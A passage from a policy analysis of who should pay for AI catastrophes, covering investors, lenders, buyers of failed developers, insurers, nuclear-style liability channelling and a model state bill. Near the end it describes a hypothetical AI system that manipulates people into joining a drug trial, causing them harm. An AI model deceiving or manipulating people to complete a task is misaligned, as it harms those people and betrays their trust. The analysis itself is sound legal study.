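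No court has decided that yet. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the case with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). First County Bank had opposed combining them. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Another suit, filed by a Pennsylvania woman in March, also accuses Microsoft of helping to rush ChatGPT to market, according to Redmond's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026).

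### Would liability drive investors off safety boards?

If reviewing a developer's safety makes an investor liable, the investor has a reason to stop. Suppose a cloud partner owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. Each year there is a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer and leave $500 billion of damages unpaid. If the partner puts its own experts on the developer's safety board, that chance falls to 0.1 percent.

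Under ordinary limited liability, the partner has a reason to join the board, because joining cuts the expected loss on its $100 billion stake from $200 million to $100 million a year. If the law made any investor on the board liable for the whole shortfall, staying would cost the partner an average of $600 million a year, while leaving would cost it $200 million. The partner would therefore leave, which would double the risk and deprive victims of the second payer.

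Proportional liability avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the partner is on the board. The partner would expect to lose $150 million a year if it stayed on the board and $300 million if it left. Liability only for careless reviews could also work, since a careful partner would owe nothing for joining, but the partner would have to trust a court to recognize a careful review after a disaster. If neither rule is available, a legislature could require any shareholder above a certain size to take part in safety reviews, so that it could not escape liability by leaving the board.

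A test based on capacity to control falls between these cases. A partner that resigned from the board but kept a contractual veto over releases would remain liable. To avoid liability, it would have to give up the veto too, much as banks had reason to give up their powers over borrowers after *Fleet Factors*.

### How lenders finance data centers

Lenders are often further from the developer than shareholders are. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The companies will pay for part of this from their own income, while other projects rely on lenders and a separate company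 created for the purpose.

In October 2025, for example, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint company to develop Meta's $27 billion data center in Louisiana. The funds own 80 percent of the company and Meta owns the rest. Meta rents the finished buildings for an initial four years, with options to extend, and guarantees part of the site's value if Meta leaves early. Investors who bought bonds to finance the project depend on Meta's rent and that guarantee.

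This kind of borrower is a special-purpose company, which owns one project and does little else. Much of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Lenders may take the building, the chips and the right to collect rent as security. Sometimes there is another company between the lender and the developer, such as a cloud host that leases the site and rents out its chips by the hour.

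### Could these lenders monitor safety?

Bellon's evidence suggests that banks restrained pollution when they faced liability, but a bank that lent to a chemical plant dealt directly with the polluter. A data-center lender often has no contract with the developer. It can inspect the construction site and read the tenant's accounts, but it would learn almost nothing from them about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

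The lender also risks less from a dangerous model than from polluted land. Solvent in the soil reduces the value of the lender's collateral, but chips that ran a dangerous model still work, and another developer can rent them. If Meta or Microsoft rents the site, it will probably keep paying rent even if a developer that uses the site causes a disaster. Lenders risk more when the rent depends on a developer such as Anthropic, but even they have no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that makes the developer fail.

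If a developer had a 0.1 percent chance each year of leaving a $100 billion shortfall, a lender liable for all of it would need to add 0.4 percentage points to the interest on a $25 billion loan. If liability were capped at the size of the loan, the lender would need to add 0.1 points. Either charge is affordable, but it would make the developer more careful only if the lender could tell safe developers from unsafe ones and the safe ones received a discount through lower rent. A lender could ask for an outside safety certificate, but the cloud host is better placed to do that because it can cut off the developer's access to chips.

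When a developer goes bankrupt, a secured lender takes its collateral first and victims share what remains with the other creditors. If victims came first, the developer's lenders would have to consider the risk of an accident, as lenders did after the Apex Oil ruling. But the victims' priority would not cover a data center owned by a special-purpose company, because the building and chips would not be part of the bankrupt developer's property.

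Lenders that deal directly with developers are therefore the better candidates for a limited form of liability. They can demand safety audits and incident reports in the loan contract and refuse to renew a short-term loan after a bad result. A law could cap their liability at the amount they lent and protect lenders that only financed a building.

### What happens to the model when a developer fails

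A failed developer's most valuable property may be its model weights, which someone can copy and run elsewhere the same day. Its researchers can leave for a competitor. A buyer may want to keep the developer's contracts with customers and cloud hosts. Whether the buyer inherits liability depends on how it acquires these assets.

A company that merges with the developer takes on all its debts, as it would a polluter's. In a US bankruptcy sale, however, the judge can let the buyer take the property free of existing claims. Victims of an earlier disaster then claim against the money from the sale. The buyer can choose which contracts to take over, though it must usually cover any missed payments on them. Hiring the developer's employees does not transfer its liability to the new employer.

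A bankruptcy sale order does not always protect the buyer from claims over the old company's products. In 2009 a new company bought most of General Motors' business out of bankruptcy. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale order did not block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known or should have known of the defect and had not notified the cars' owners. In *Grumman Olson*, a federal court in New York ruled in 2012 that a sale order could not stop a claim by a driver who was hurt years after the sale in a truck made before it, because the driver could not have filed a claim before the injury. Someone harmed by an old copy of a failed developer's model could make the same argument.

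In a third kind of deal, the buyer takes what made the developer valuable but leaves the company in existence. In 2024 Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, a small developer, and hired most of its staff. Google's deal with Character Technologies that year was similar. The buyer does not acquire the company and usually does not take on its debts. Under the traditional rules the buyer is not a successor, mainly because the two companies still have different owners.

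What victims can recover then depends on what happens to the license fee. If it stays in the old company, they can claim it. If the old company pays it out to shareholders and later fails, victims can recover the payment only if they can show that it was improper, for example because the company was already insolvent. Hansmann and Kraakman note that shareholders of a dissolved company usually remain liable for three to five years, up to the amount they received. If thieves copied the model before the company closed, that period may end before the copy causes harm.

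California and a few other states have a broader rule for dangerous products, called the product-line theory. A buyer that takes over a manufacturer's business and keeps making the same product can be liable for injuries from units the old company sold. Courts have applied this rule mainly where the sale left victims with nobody else to sue. It might cover a company that licensed a developer's model, hired its team and continued the same service, if the court accepted that the model was a product and treated the license as a takeover.

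### A defense for buyers

Making every buyer pay for past harm could leave victims with less. Suppose a developer owes victims $300 billion, and its model, contracts and other property are worth $60 billion to a buyer. The buyer will not buy if it must take on the debt, but without the debt it will pay up to $60 billion, which victims can share with the other creditors. Chen's finding that pollution fell after Congress protected buyers of contaminated land also supports selling without the debt, since a developer that can sell its old models has more to lose.

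The Superfund defense for buyers could be adapted to AI to protect a buyer from claims over harm that occurred before the purchase and over copies the old developer had already released. The buyer would still be liable for harm from any copy it ran or distributed. A buyer with close financial ties to the seller would not qualify, because otherwise a developer's owners could buy back their model and leave the debts behind.

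Before the purchase, the buyer would have to commission an outside safety evaluation and examine the developer's incident reports, security records and earlier test results. Afterwards, it would have to secure the weights, correct or withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, report what it found and help investigators. It would also have to keep a sealed copy of the original model, because retraining could destroy evidence victims need. A buyer that discovered a serious flaw and kept selling the model would lose the defense, as Ashley II did when it left the drainage pits unfilled.

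The same conditions should apply to anyone who licenses a developer's main model and hires most of its technical staff, but not to someone who only hires a few researchers. Otherwise, buyers would choose that kind of deal to avoid the conditions. The license fee would have to stay in the old company, or in a trust, until known victims had made their claims.

If the government had paid to secure or repair the model before the sale, it could recover from the buyer either its unpaid costs or the value its work had added, whichever was smaller. If it spent $2 billion and made the model worth $500 million more, the buyer would owe at most $500 million. As with contaminated land, the buyer would know about the charge before the sale and could offer less for the model.

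## Insurers

An insurer becomes liable for someone else's accidents only by agreeing to it, in return for a premium and up to a limit. A legislature that wants insurers to share the cost of an AI catastrophe can require developers to buy cover, but it cannot easily make insurers sell it. Most insurers would lose little business by refusing to cover AI developers, whereas a cloud host that refused to serve them would lose a large part of its business. Insurers can also leave a market quickly, as most did with pollution cover in the 1980s.

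Since 2002, US law has required companies that insure commercial property to offer cover against terrorism, but Congress also promised that the federal government would pay most of the largest losses.

### How much insurers could pay

Trout estimated in December 2025 that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, provide a few billion dollars of cover each, and a company can combine several. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments are now about ten times Trout's estimate.

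US property and casualty insurers, which cover physical damage and legal liability, have a combined surplus (assets minus what they already owe) of about $1.1 trillion. But that surplus also backs their policies on houses, cars and factories across the country. Trout roughly estimates that all these policies together provide between $30 trillion and $45 trillion of cover. Paying for a $200 billion AI catastrophe would use up 18 percent of the surplus at once, and insurers would have to raise prices or cut other cover to rebuild it.

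Developers seem to have bought far less than $20 billion. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

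Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI accidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this warning agrees with Trout's figures.

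### Why insurers are excluding AI

Most older policies did not mention AI. A company's general liability policy might pay if its chatbot's bad advice injured someone, and a policy for technology errors might pay if faulty AI-written code cost a customer money. Trout notes that courts tend to favor the policyholder when the wording is unclear, so insurers may have covered AI accidents for years without charging for them.

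This accidental cover would rarely extend to a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so an attack on a power grid might not be covered. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If that limit is $5 million and one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

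In late 2025, insurers began to exclude AI explicitly from their policies. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely includes it. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick.

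Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked to exclude AI, and regulators approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

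Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims costing $1 billion in total, and it will seldom see more than 130. But if all the companies use the same model and one flaw harms them all, the insurer owes $100 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford this kind of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

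New companies are selling cover for smaller AI accidents. Testudo has launched a policy for harm caused by a company's generative AI, according to S&P Global. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that private insurance develops most easily where victims are identifiable and harm is easy to measure. Both conditions hold when a chatbot misquotes a price, but neither does in a pandemic.

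Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, worries that the exclusions will make companies reluctant to use AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market that would speed up adoption. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, suggests that insurers keep covering AI but make good risk management a condition of the policy.

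Both proposals mainly concern companies that use AI, but the exclusions also affect victims of a developer that cannot pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be liable for harm when the developer is insolvent. If the deployer's insurance excludes AI, victims can collect only from the deployer's own assets.

### What $20 billion of cover would change

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. If the developer buys $20 billion of cover, the largest policy available, victims can collect $25 billion instead of $5 billion, or 12.5 percent of their losses instead of 2.5 percent. Insurance money generally goes to the injured people rather than the developer's other creditors, so cloud hosts with unpaid bills would not take a share of the $20 billion.

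Insurance's effect on safety depends on how the insurer sets the premium. The table adds insurance to the developer's earlier choice of safety regimes and assumes that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The flat premium of $200 million is the expected payout under the basic regime, which the developer would choose without insurance.

| Safety regime | Total cost without insurance | Total cost with a flat premium | Total cost if the premium tracks safety |
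|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $260 million | $260 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $275 million | $175 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $405 million | $225 million |

With a flat premium, the developer still chooses the basic regime, because a catastrophe would wipe out its own $5 billion with or without insurance, and better precautions would not lower the premium. If the premium depends on safety, the developer chooses the advanced regime, and the risk falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. It still rejects the comprehensive regime, because the two companies together have only $25 billion at stake, less than the $37.5 billion threshold.

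Insurance does less for a developer as rich as Anthropic, which could pay for a $200 billion catastrophe out of its own cash. A $20 billion policy would mostly protect its shareholders, and could even make smaller accidents more likely. Suppose an accident would cost $20 billion and each safety regime reduces its probability as before. Without insurance, a rich developer would choose the advanced regime, at a total cost of $150 million. With full cover at a flat premium, it would save nothing by being careful, so it would spend nothing on safety and the risk would be four times as high.

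This tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of any claim, known as the deductible. With a $5 billion deductible, the rich developer would choose the basic regime, which is safer than no precautions but less safe than what it would choose uninsured. To restore the uninsured level of care, the insurer would also have to charge a lower premium if the developer took better precautions.

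Trout doubts that leaders of the largest developers, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for an accident. If they would not, insurance will improve safety only if insurers find out what developers are doing and insist on changes.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurers can inspect a customer, require particular precautions, charge less for a good record and refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions. They sometimes also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

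LawAI, a think tank, argues that insurers try to reduce risk out of self-interest. Lower risk lets them offer lower premiums and win customers, and once they have sold a policy, every accident they prevent saves them money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and devices that record how people drive.

However, an insurer that issues a $20 billion policy pays $20 billion whether the catastrophe costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. It therefore has a reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no reason to reduce the damage above $20 billion. Trout argues that precautions against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones if the two are related. This seems likely to hold for better protection of model weights, which makes every kind of misuse by thieves harder. It is less likely to hold for emergency plans meant to contain a disaster that has already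 exceeded the policy limit.

Some legal scholars, including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), think insurers seldom improve safety. Trout summarizes the critics' examples, in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with each other, or charged too little in order to gain market share. Some encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying superficially or hiding information. An AI developer might hide information by having its lawyers commission a safety test so that the results stay confidential.

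Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the criticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), drawing on cybersecurity. The history of cyber insurance supports much of their case. For years, many insurers sold policies after little more than a questionnaire about the customer's defenses. They raised prices and began to insist on basic protections, such as a second login step, only after ransomware claims surged around 2020. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

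Insurers eventually improved security, but they first needed thousands of claims to learn which protections to demand. Developers and their insurers may not see that many claims before a catastrophe. They also cannot simply reuse the cyber questionnaires if Erin Kenneally is right that standard cyber protections did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports her figure. Kenneally has an interest in the claim because her company aims to supply insurers with better evidence.

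### Two ways to require cover

Trout proposes a mandate designed to avoid many of these failures. It would apply only to catastrophic accidents that mainly hurt people other than the developer's customers. Developers already have a good reason to fix routine errors, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because customers can switch to a competitor. People who catch an engineered virus have no such power over the developer.

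Ideally, one specialist insurer would cover all the major developers. It would have no rivals to undercut it. Like any company that dealt with all the developers, it could hold them to the same precautions and would gain from funding safety research. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to watch them.

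Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only the business that owns it. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025), OpenAI discussed setting up a captive in 2025. A captive can help victims by setting money aside before the developer spends it on chips. But all the money comes from the developer, and nobody outside the company has to judge whether its models are safe.

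Trout's employer, an AI insurer, could gain from a mandate, though it did not fund the research. The proposal also has drawbacks. A single insurer could overcharge, since developers would have no other insurer to turn to. A mutual owned by a few competitors might be lenient with all of them, or set conditions that kept newcomers out. A regulator would have to supervise the insurer's prices and safety rules, and would need much of the insurer's expertise to do so.

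Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with an insurance requirement that increases with the danger. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm each AI system would be likely to cause. If the law required that much cover before release, developers could not sell a model that no insurer would accept, so insurers would in effect decide which models were safe enough. For the most dangerous models, the requirement could far exceed $20 billion and amount to a ban.

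Weil and Trout also differ on when the insurer should start paying. Trout reports that Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. A developer with $203 billion in assets and a $20 billion policy would then be insured for losses between $203 billion and $223 billion. This avoids moral hazard, because the developer loses everything before the insurer pays, and it provides money for victims when the developer has none left. But a developer would gain nothing from such a policy and would not buy it unless the law required it. Trout thinks the point at which the insurer starts paying should also depend on how companies behave when their survival is at stake.

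Weil proposes that courts account for harm too large to insure by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. This works only if such near misses are common. If each award were limited to $20 billion, the awards could account for a catastrophe costing $20 trillion if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only $200 billion if there were 10. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay these awards themselves.

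### Pricing an accident that has never happened

Either mandate would make developers more careful only if insurers could tell safer developers from riskier ones. Insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, and AI Frontiers identifies the lack of past claims as the main obstacle to insuring AI. Trout uses nuclear power, terrorism and cyberattacks as case studies of how insurers price catastrophes.

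US insurers began to cover commercial nuclear plants in 1957, when the industry had almost no accident record. They formed pools so that each company bore a small part of any loss, and at first they limited cover to $60 million per plant. Their engineers inspected the plants, and the insurers set aside much of the premium and refunded it about ten years later if claims had stayed low, which partly compensated plants that had overpaid at the start.

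Refunds would work less well for AI catastrophes because ten years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer's risk is low. A developer with a 1 percent annual risk has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for a developer with a 0.1 percent annual risk. An insurer that refunded both premiums would reward the riskier developer for its luck. Insurers could learn more from near misses, such as failed attempts to steal a model, if developers reported them.

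After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers could not predict how often terrorists would strike, but they could estimate the damage a truck bomb would do at a particular address. They therefore limited how much property they insured in any one neighborhood. An AI insurer could similarly limit how many of the hospitals it covered relied on the same model. But a virus designed with that model could spread anywhere, so the insurer could not avoid the loss by choosing its customers. The government also bore most of the extreme risk from terrorism, and the think tank FDD (2025) wants Congress to do the same for cyberattacks.

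Cyber insurers have far more claims data, yet they still avoid the largest losses. Since 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously disrupt a country. Insurers may therefore use data on small accidents to price cover for them and still refuse to cover a catastrophe.

Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers discusses as a backstop. Investors earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They would also need the data that insurers lack, though each could choose to risk only a small amount.

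An insurer without past claims could instead estimate how likely each step leading to a catastrophe is. Suppose criminals try ten times a year to use a model for a biological attack, its safeguards fail in one attempt in ten, and one in 1,000 attackers who get past them causes a catastrophe. The annual risk is 0.1 percent, so a $20 billion policy should cost at least $20 million a year. Halving the safeguards' failure rate would save the developer $10 million a year.

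Weil expects insurers to rely on model evaluations, which could measure how often the safeguards fail. But nobody can safely test how many attackers would then succeed. If the true figure is one in 100, the policy should cost $200 million, and better safeguards should save the developer $100 million. The insurer would still reward the right precaution, but the discount would be only a tenth as large as it should be.

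## Keeping liability on the developer alone

US nuclear law takes the opposite approach to Superfund. When a reactor harms the public, its operator is responsible for the damages, and the companies that designed, supplied and financed the plant pay victims nothing. Lawyers call this exclusive liability, or channelling. Applied to AI, it would make the developer liable for a catastrophe and exempt its cloud hosts, chip suppliers, investors and lenders.

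### The case for one liable company

Exclusive liability would avoid many lawsuits of the kind between companies that added to Superfund's transaction costs, because the developer would have nobody to sue for contribution. It would still argue with victims about whether its model had caused their injuries.

Keeping liability on the developer alone could also make better use of scarce insurance. Suppose insurers are willing to risk a total of $20 billion on one AI catastrophe. If the developer, its cloud host and two deployers could all be liable, insurers might sell each of them a $5 billion policy. If a court then held only the developer liable, victims could collect $5 billion of insurance and the other $15 billion would go unused. Under exclusive liability, insurers could insure the developer for the full $20 billion. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*,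 also expects exclusive liability to lead to fewer lawsuits and lower premiums.

Suppliers may also refuse to sell to a dangerous industry if one sale could ruin them. A company that earns $1 million from a reactor valve won't accept a share of the liability for a $10 billion accident. This argument is weaker for AI now, because cloud hosts have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with developers without being shielded from liability. It would be stronger if a legislature were about to make hosts jointly and severally liable.

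Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, require them to carry insurance, and cap what they owe. Trout answers the concern that a cap invites moral hazard by noting that a company can never lose more than it has. A cap set well above the developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore leave the developer with more at stake than it has now.

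Trout also argued in 2024 that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. That figure now looks low, because Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone slightly exceed it. The cap would therefore protect its shareholders from losses they could bear. In the earlier example, the company would need to have $3.6 trillion at stake before it would pay for the best precautions against a $10 trillion accident, and the cap would leave it even further from that amount.

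### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress created the nuclear liability system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after the industry's supporters argued that utilities and reactor suppliers needed limits on their liability. Reactor owners must assume all liability for damages that courts award to the public and must waive most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

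The Price-Anderson Act protects suppliers by extending the nuclear operator's coverage to anyone else who may be liable for an accident. A victim can still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's coverage pays the damages. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents nuclear contractors, argues that this "omnibus" coverage makes claims quicker to settle. One federal court also handles all the claims from an accident.

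The table uses July 2025 figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The commission licenses and inspects US reactors.

| Source of money | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Charge of up to $158 million on each of 95 reactors | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
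| Total | About $16.3 billion |

If an accident caused $4 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would share the remaining $3.5 billion, or about $37 million per reactor. They would owe this only after the accident, so they do not have to set the money aside beforehand. The Act limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor per year. If an accident required the full $158 million per reactor, the owners would take more than six years to pay it.

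The industry owes nothing above the total in the table. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

### From Three Mile Island to Fukushima

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available for claims, and help was in place by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some did. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

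The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts claims and legal costs from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at about $71 million, roughly half of the insurance available. Evacuees got help within days, which is the strongest evidence for having one payer. But the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Agreeing in advance who will pay does not settle what harm an accident caused, and establishing the harm would probably be the harder question after an AI catastrophe.

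No US accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance, so the charge on other reactors is untested. Three reactors at Fukushima released radiation in 2011, and damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because the charge would apply once for each damaged reactor. Victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $42 billion or more.

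### Who benefits from the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the nuclear industry does not have to insure against or pay for the full damage from the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $90 billion of damage. The industry would pay $16.3 billion, so the cap would save it up to $73.7 billion, which is worth about $737,000 a year on average. By comparison, the operator of a single-reactor site pays roughly $1.1 million a year for private insurance. The real saving is smaller, since an operator without a cap would go bankrupt before paying the full $90 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims a dependable source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

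The Act also does little to make an operator pay for its own carelessness. After a large accident, the charge is the same for the reactor that caused it as for each of the other 94. The owner of the damaged reactor still loses an expensive power plant, which gives it a strong reason to prevent a meltdown. An AI developer might lose much less if a criminal used its model to design a virus, because the model would still work.

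Freeing suppliers from liability can also make them less careful. A reactor operator can inspect parts and stop buying from a careless manufacturer. A developer could likewise avoid a cloud host that protected its model weights poorly, though this would be difficult if it depended on that host for most of its chips. For government nuclear sites, Congress authorized penalties rather than relying on customers to keep contractors careful. The Department of Energy covers all of its contractors' liability for accidents, but it can fine them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. A law that freed cloud hosts from damages could similarly authorize fines for a host that ignored a shutdown order.

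Weil argues that the nuclear model suits AI only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can rely mainly on rules to prevent accidents. Nobody yet has such rules for frontier AI, and a cap on liability would weaken one of the few incentives developers have to find better safety methods. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) also point out that capping liability does not limit the harm. But they think a cap could be a useful reward for developers that adopt strict safety standards.

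### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A more recent proposal concentrates liability on developers without capping it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause any of the following:

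- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid

Deaths and injuries over 12 months count together, so twelve accidents that each killed nine people would qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends strict liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the company has access to the evidence. A statute would make a difference because courts might not adopt the rule on their own. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them.

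The bill would apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run. If one such company trains a model and another substantially retrains it, they are jointly and severally liable, and whichever pays can seek contribution according to how much each helped to cause the harm. A start-up below the threshold that adapts the same model owes nothing. A developer that publishes its weights is responsible for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or adapted version for five years. The copies will last longer than that, but the clause would not cover a virus that someone designs with one in the sixth year.

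The bill would exempt passive investors and lenders from liability. It would also exempt companies that supply computing power or cloud hosting, as long as they do not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, evaluation or release. Amazon, for example, would not be liable for renting chips to Anthropic. A host that helped decide whether a model was safe to release would lose this exemption, but it might still avoid liability because the bill separately exempts everyone who is not a frontier developer of the model. A partner that had not trained the model would count as a frontier developer only if it had day-to-day managerial authority over the developer's work. A veto over releases might not meet this test, which resembles the *Bestfoods* test for parent companies.

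These exemptions protect hosts only from claims under the bill. Victims could still sue a host for negligence or under product liability law, so hosts would still need insurance and lawyers. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, the bill would therefore not bring all the available insurance together behind one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, would even authorize joint and several liability across the AI supply chain.

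### When the developer cannot pay

The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill makes no provision for a developer that runs out of money. It does not require insurance or minimum assets, and it creates no fund. Joint and several liability among developers helps only when more than one worked on the model. If a company with $5 billion retrains a model made by a company with $200 billion, victims of a $150 billion disaster can collect in full. If a single developer with $200 billion causes a $400 billion disaster, at least half the loss goes unpaid.

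Victims might not even receive the whole $200 billion. Suppose the developer also owes its cloud hosts $200 billion for contracts it can no longer honor. Those claims would generally rank equally with the victims', so the hosts would take a third of the money, about $67 billion, while owing the victims nothing. A legislature that wanted to exempt hosts from liability could at least put victims ahead of them in bankruptcy, although Congress would have to make that change because bankruptcy law is federal.

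The bill may also accidentally void developers' liability insurance. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the bill. This is meant to stop developers from shifting their liability onto small customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify, and the bill makes no exception for insurers. A court would probably not apply the clause to insurance, since that would leave victims worse off, but adding a sentence that exempts insurers would remove the doubt.

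Making more companies liable would not solve the problem for the worst disasters either. In an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil said that joint and several liability would raise the largest collectible loss less than tenfold. The market values given earlier support this, since Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about nine times as much as Anthropic alone. The increase would help greatly after a $1 trillion disaster, but it would make no difference if the disaster ended the legal system.

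### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Weil's punitive damages for near misses would make developers pay for the largest risks before a catastrophe happens. In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI system to run a drug trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody at the company wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage. A court would award the volunteers compensation and add punitive damages for that greater danger.

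*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024) discusses a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the disaster would cost $10 trillion and the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $200 billion could pay only 2 percent of the damages. If the same release also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller, related accident that does $50 million of harm, the court should add $10 billion of punitive damages after that accident. A 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion gives the developer an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

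Punitive damages tied to the risk would change what the developer is willing to spend on safety. Suppose a $300 million precaution would halve the risk of the disaster and reduce expected harm by $500 million. Under ordinary liability, the precaution would save the developer only $10 million, so the developer would reject it. With the punitive damages, the precaution would also halve the possible award to $5 billion and save another $500 million on average, so the developer would adopt it.

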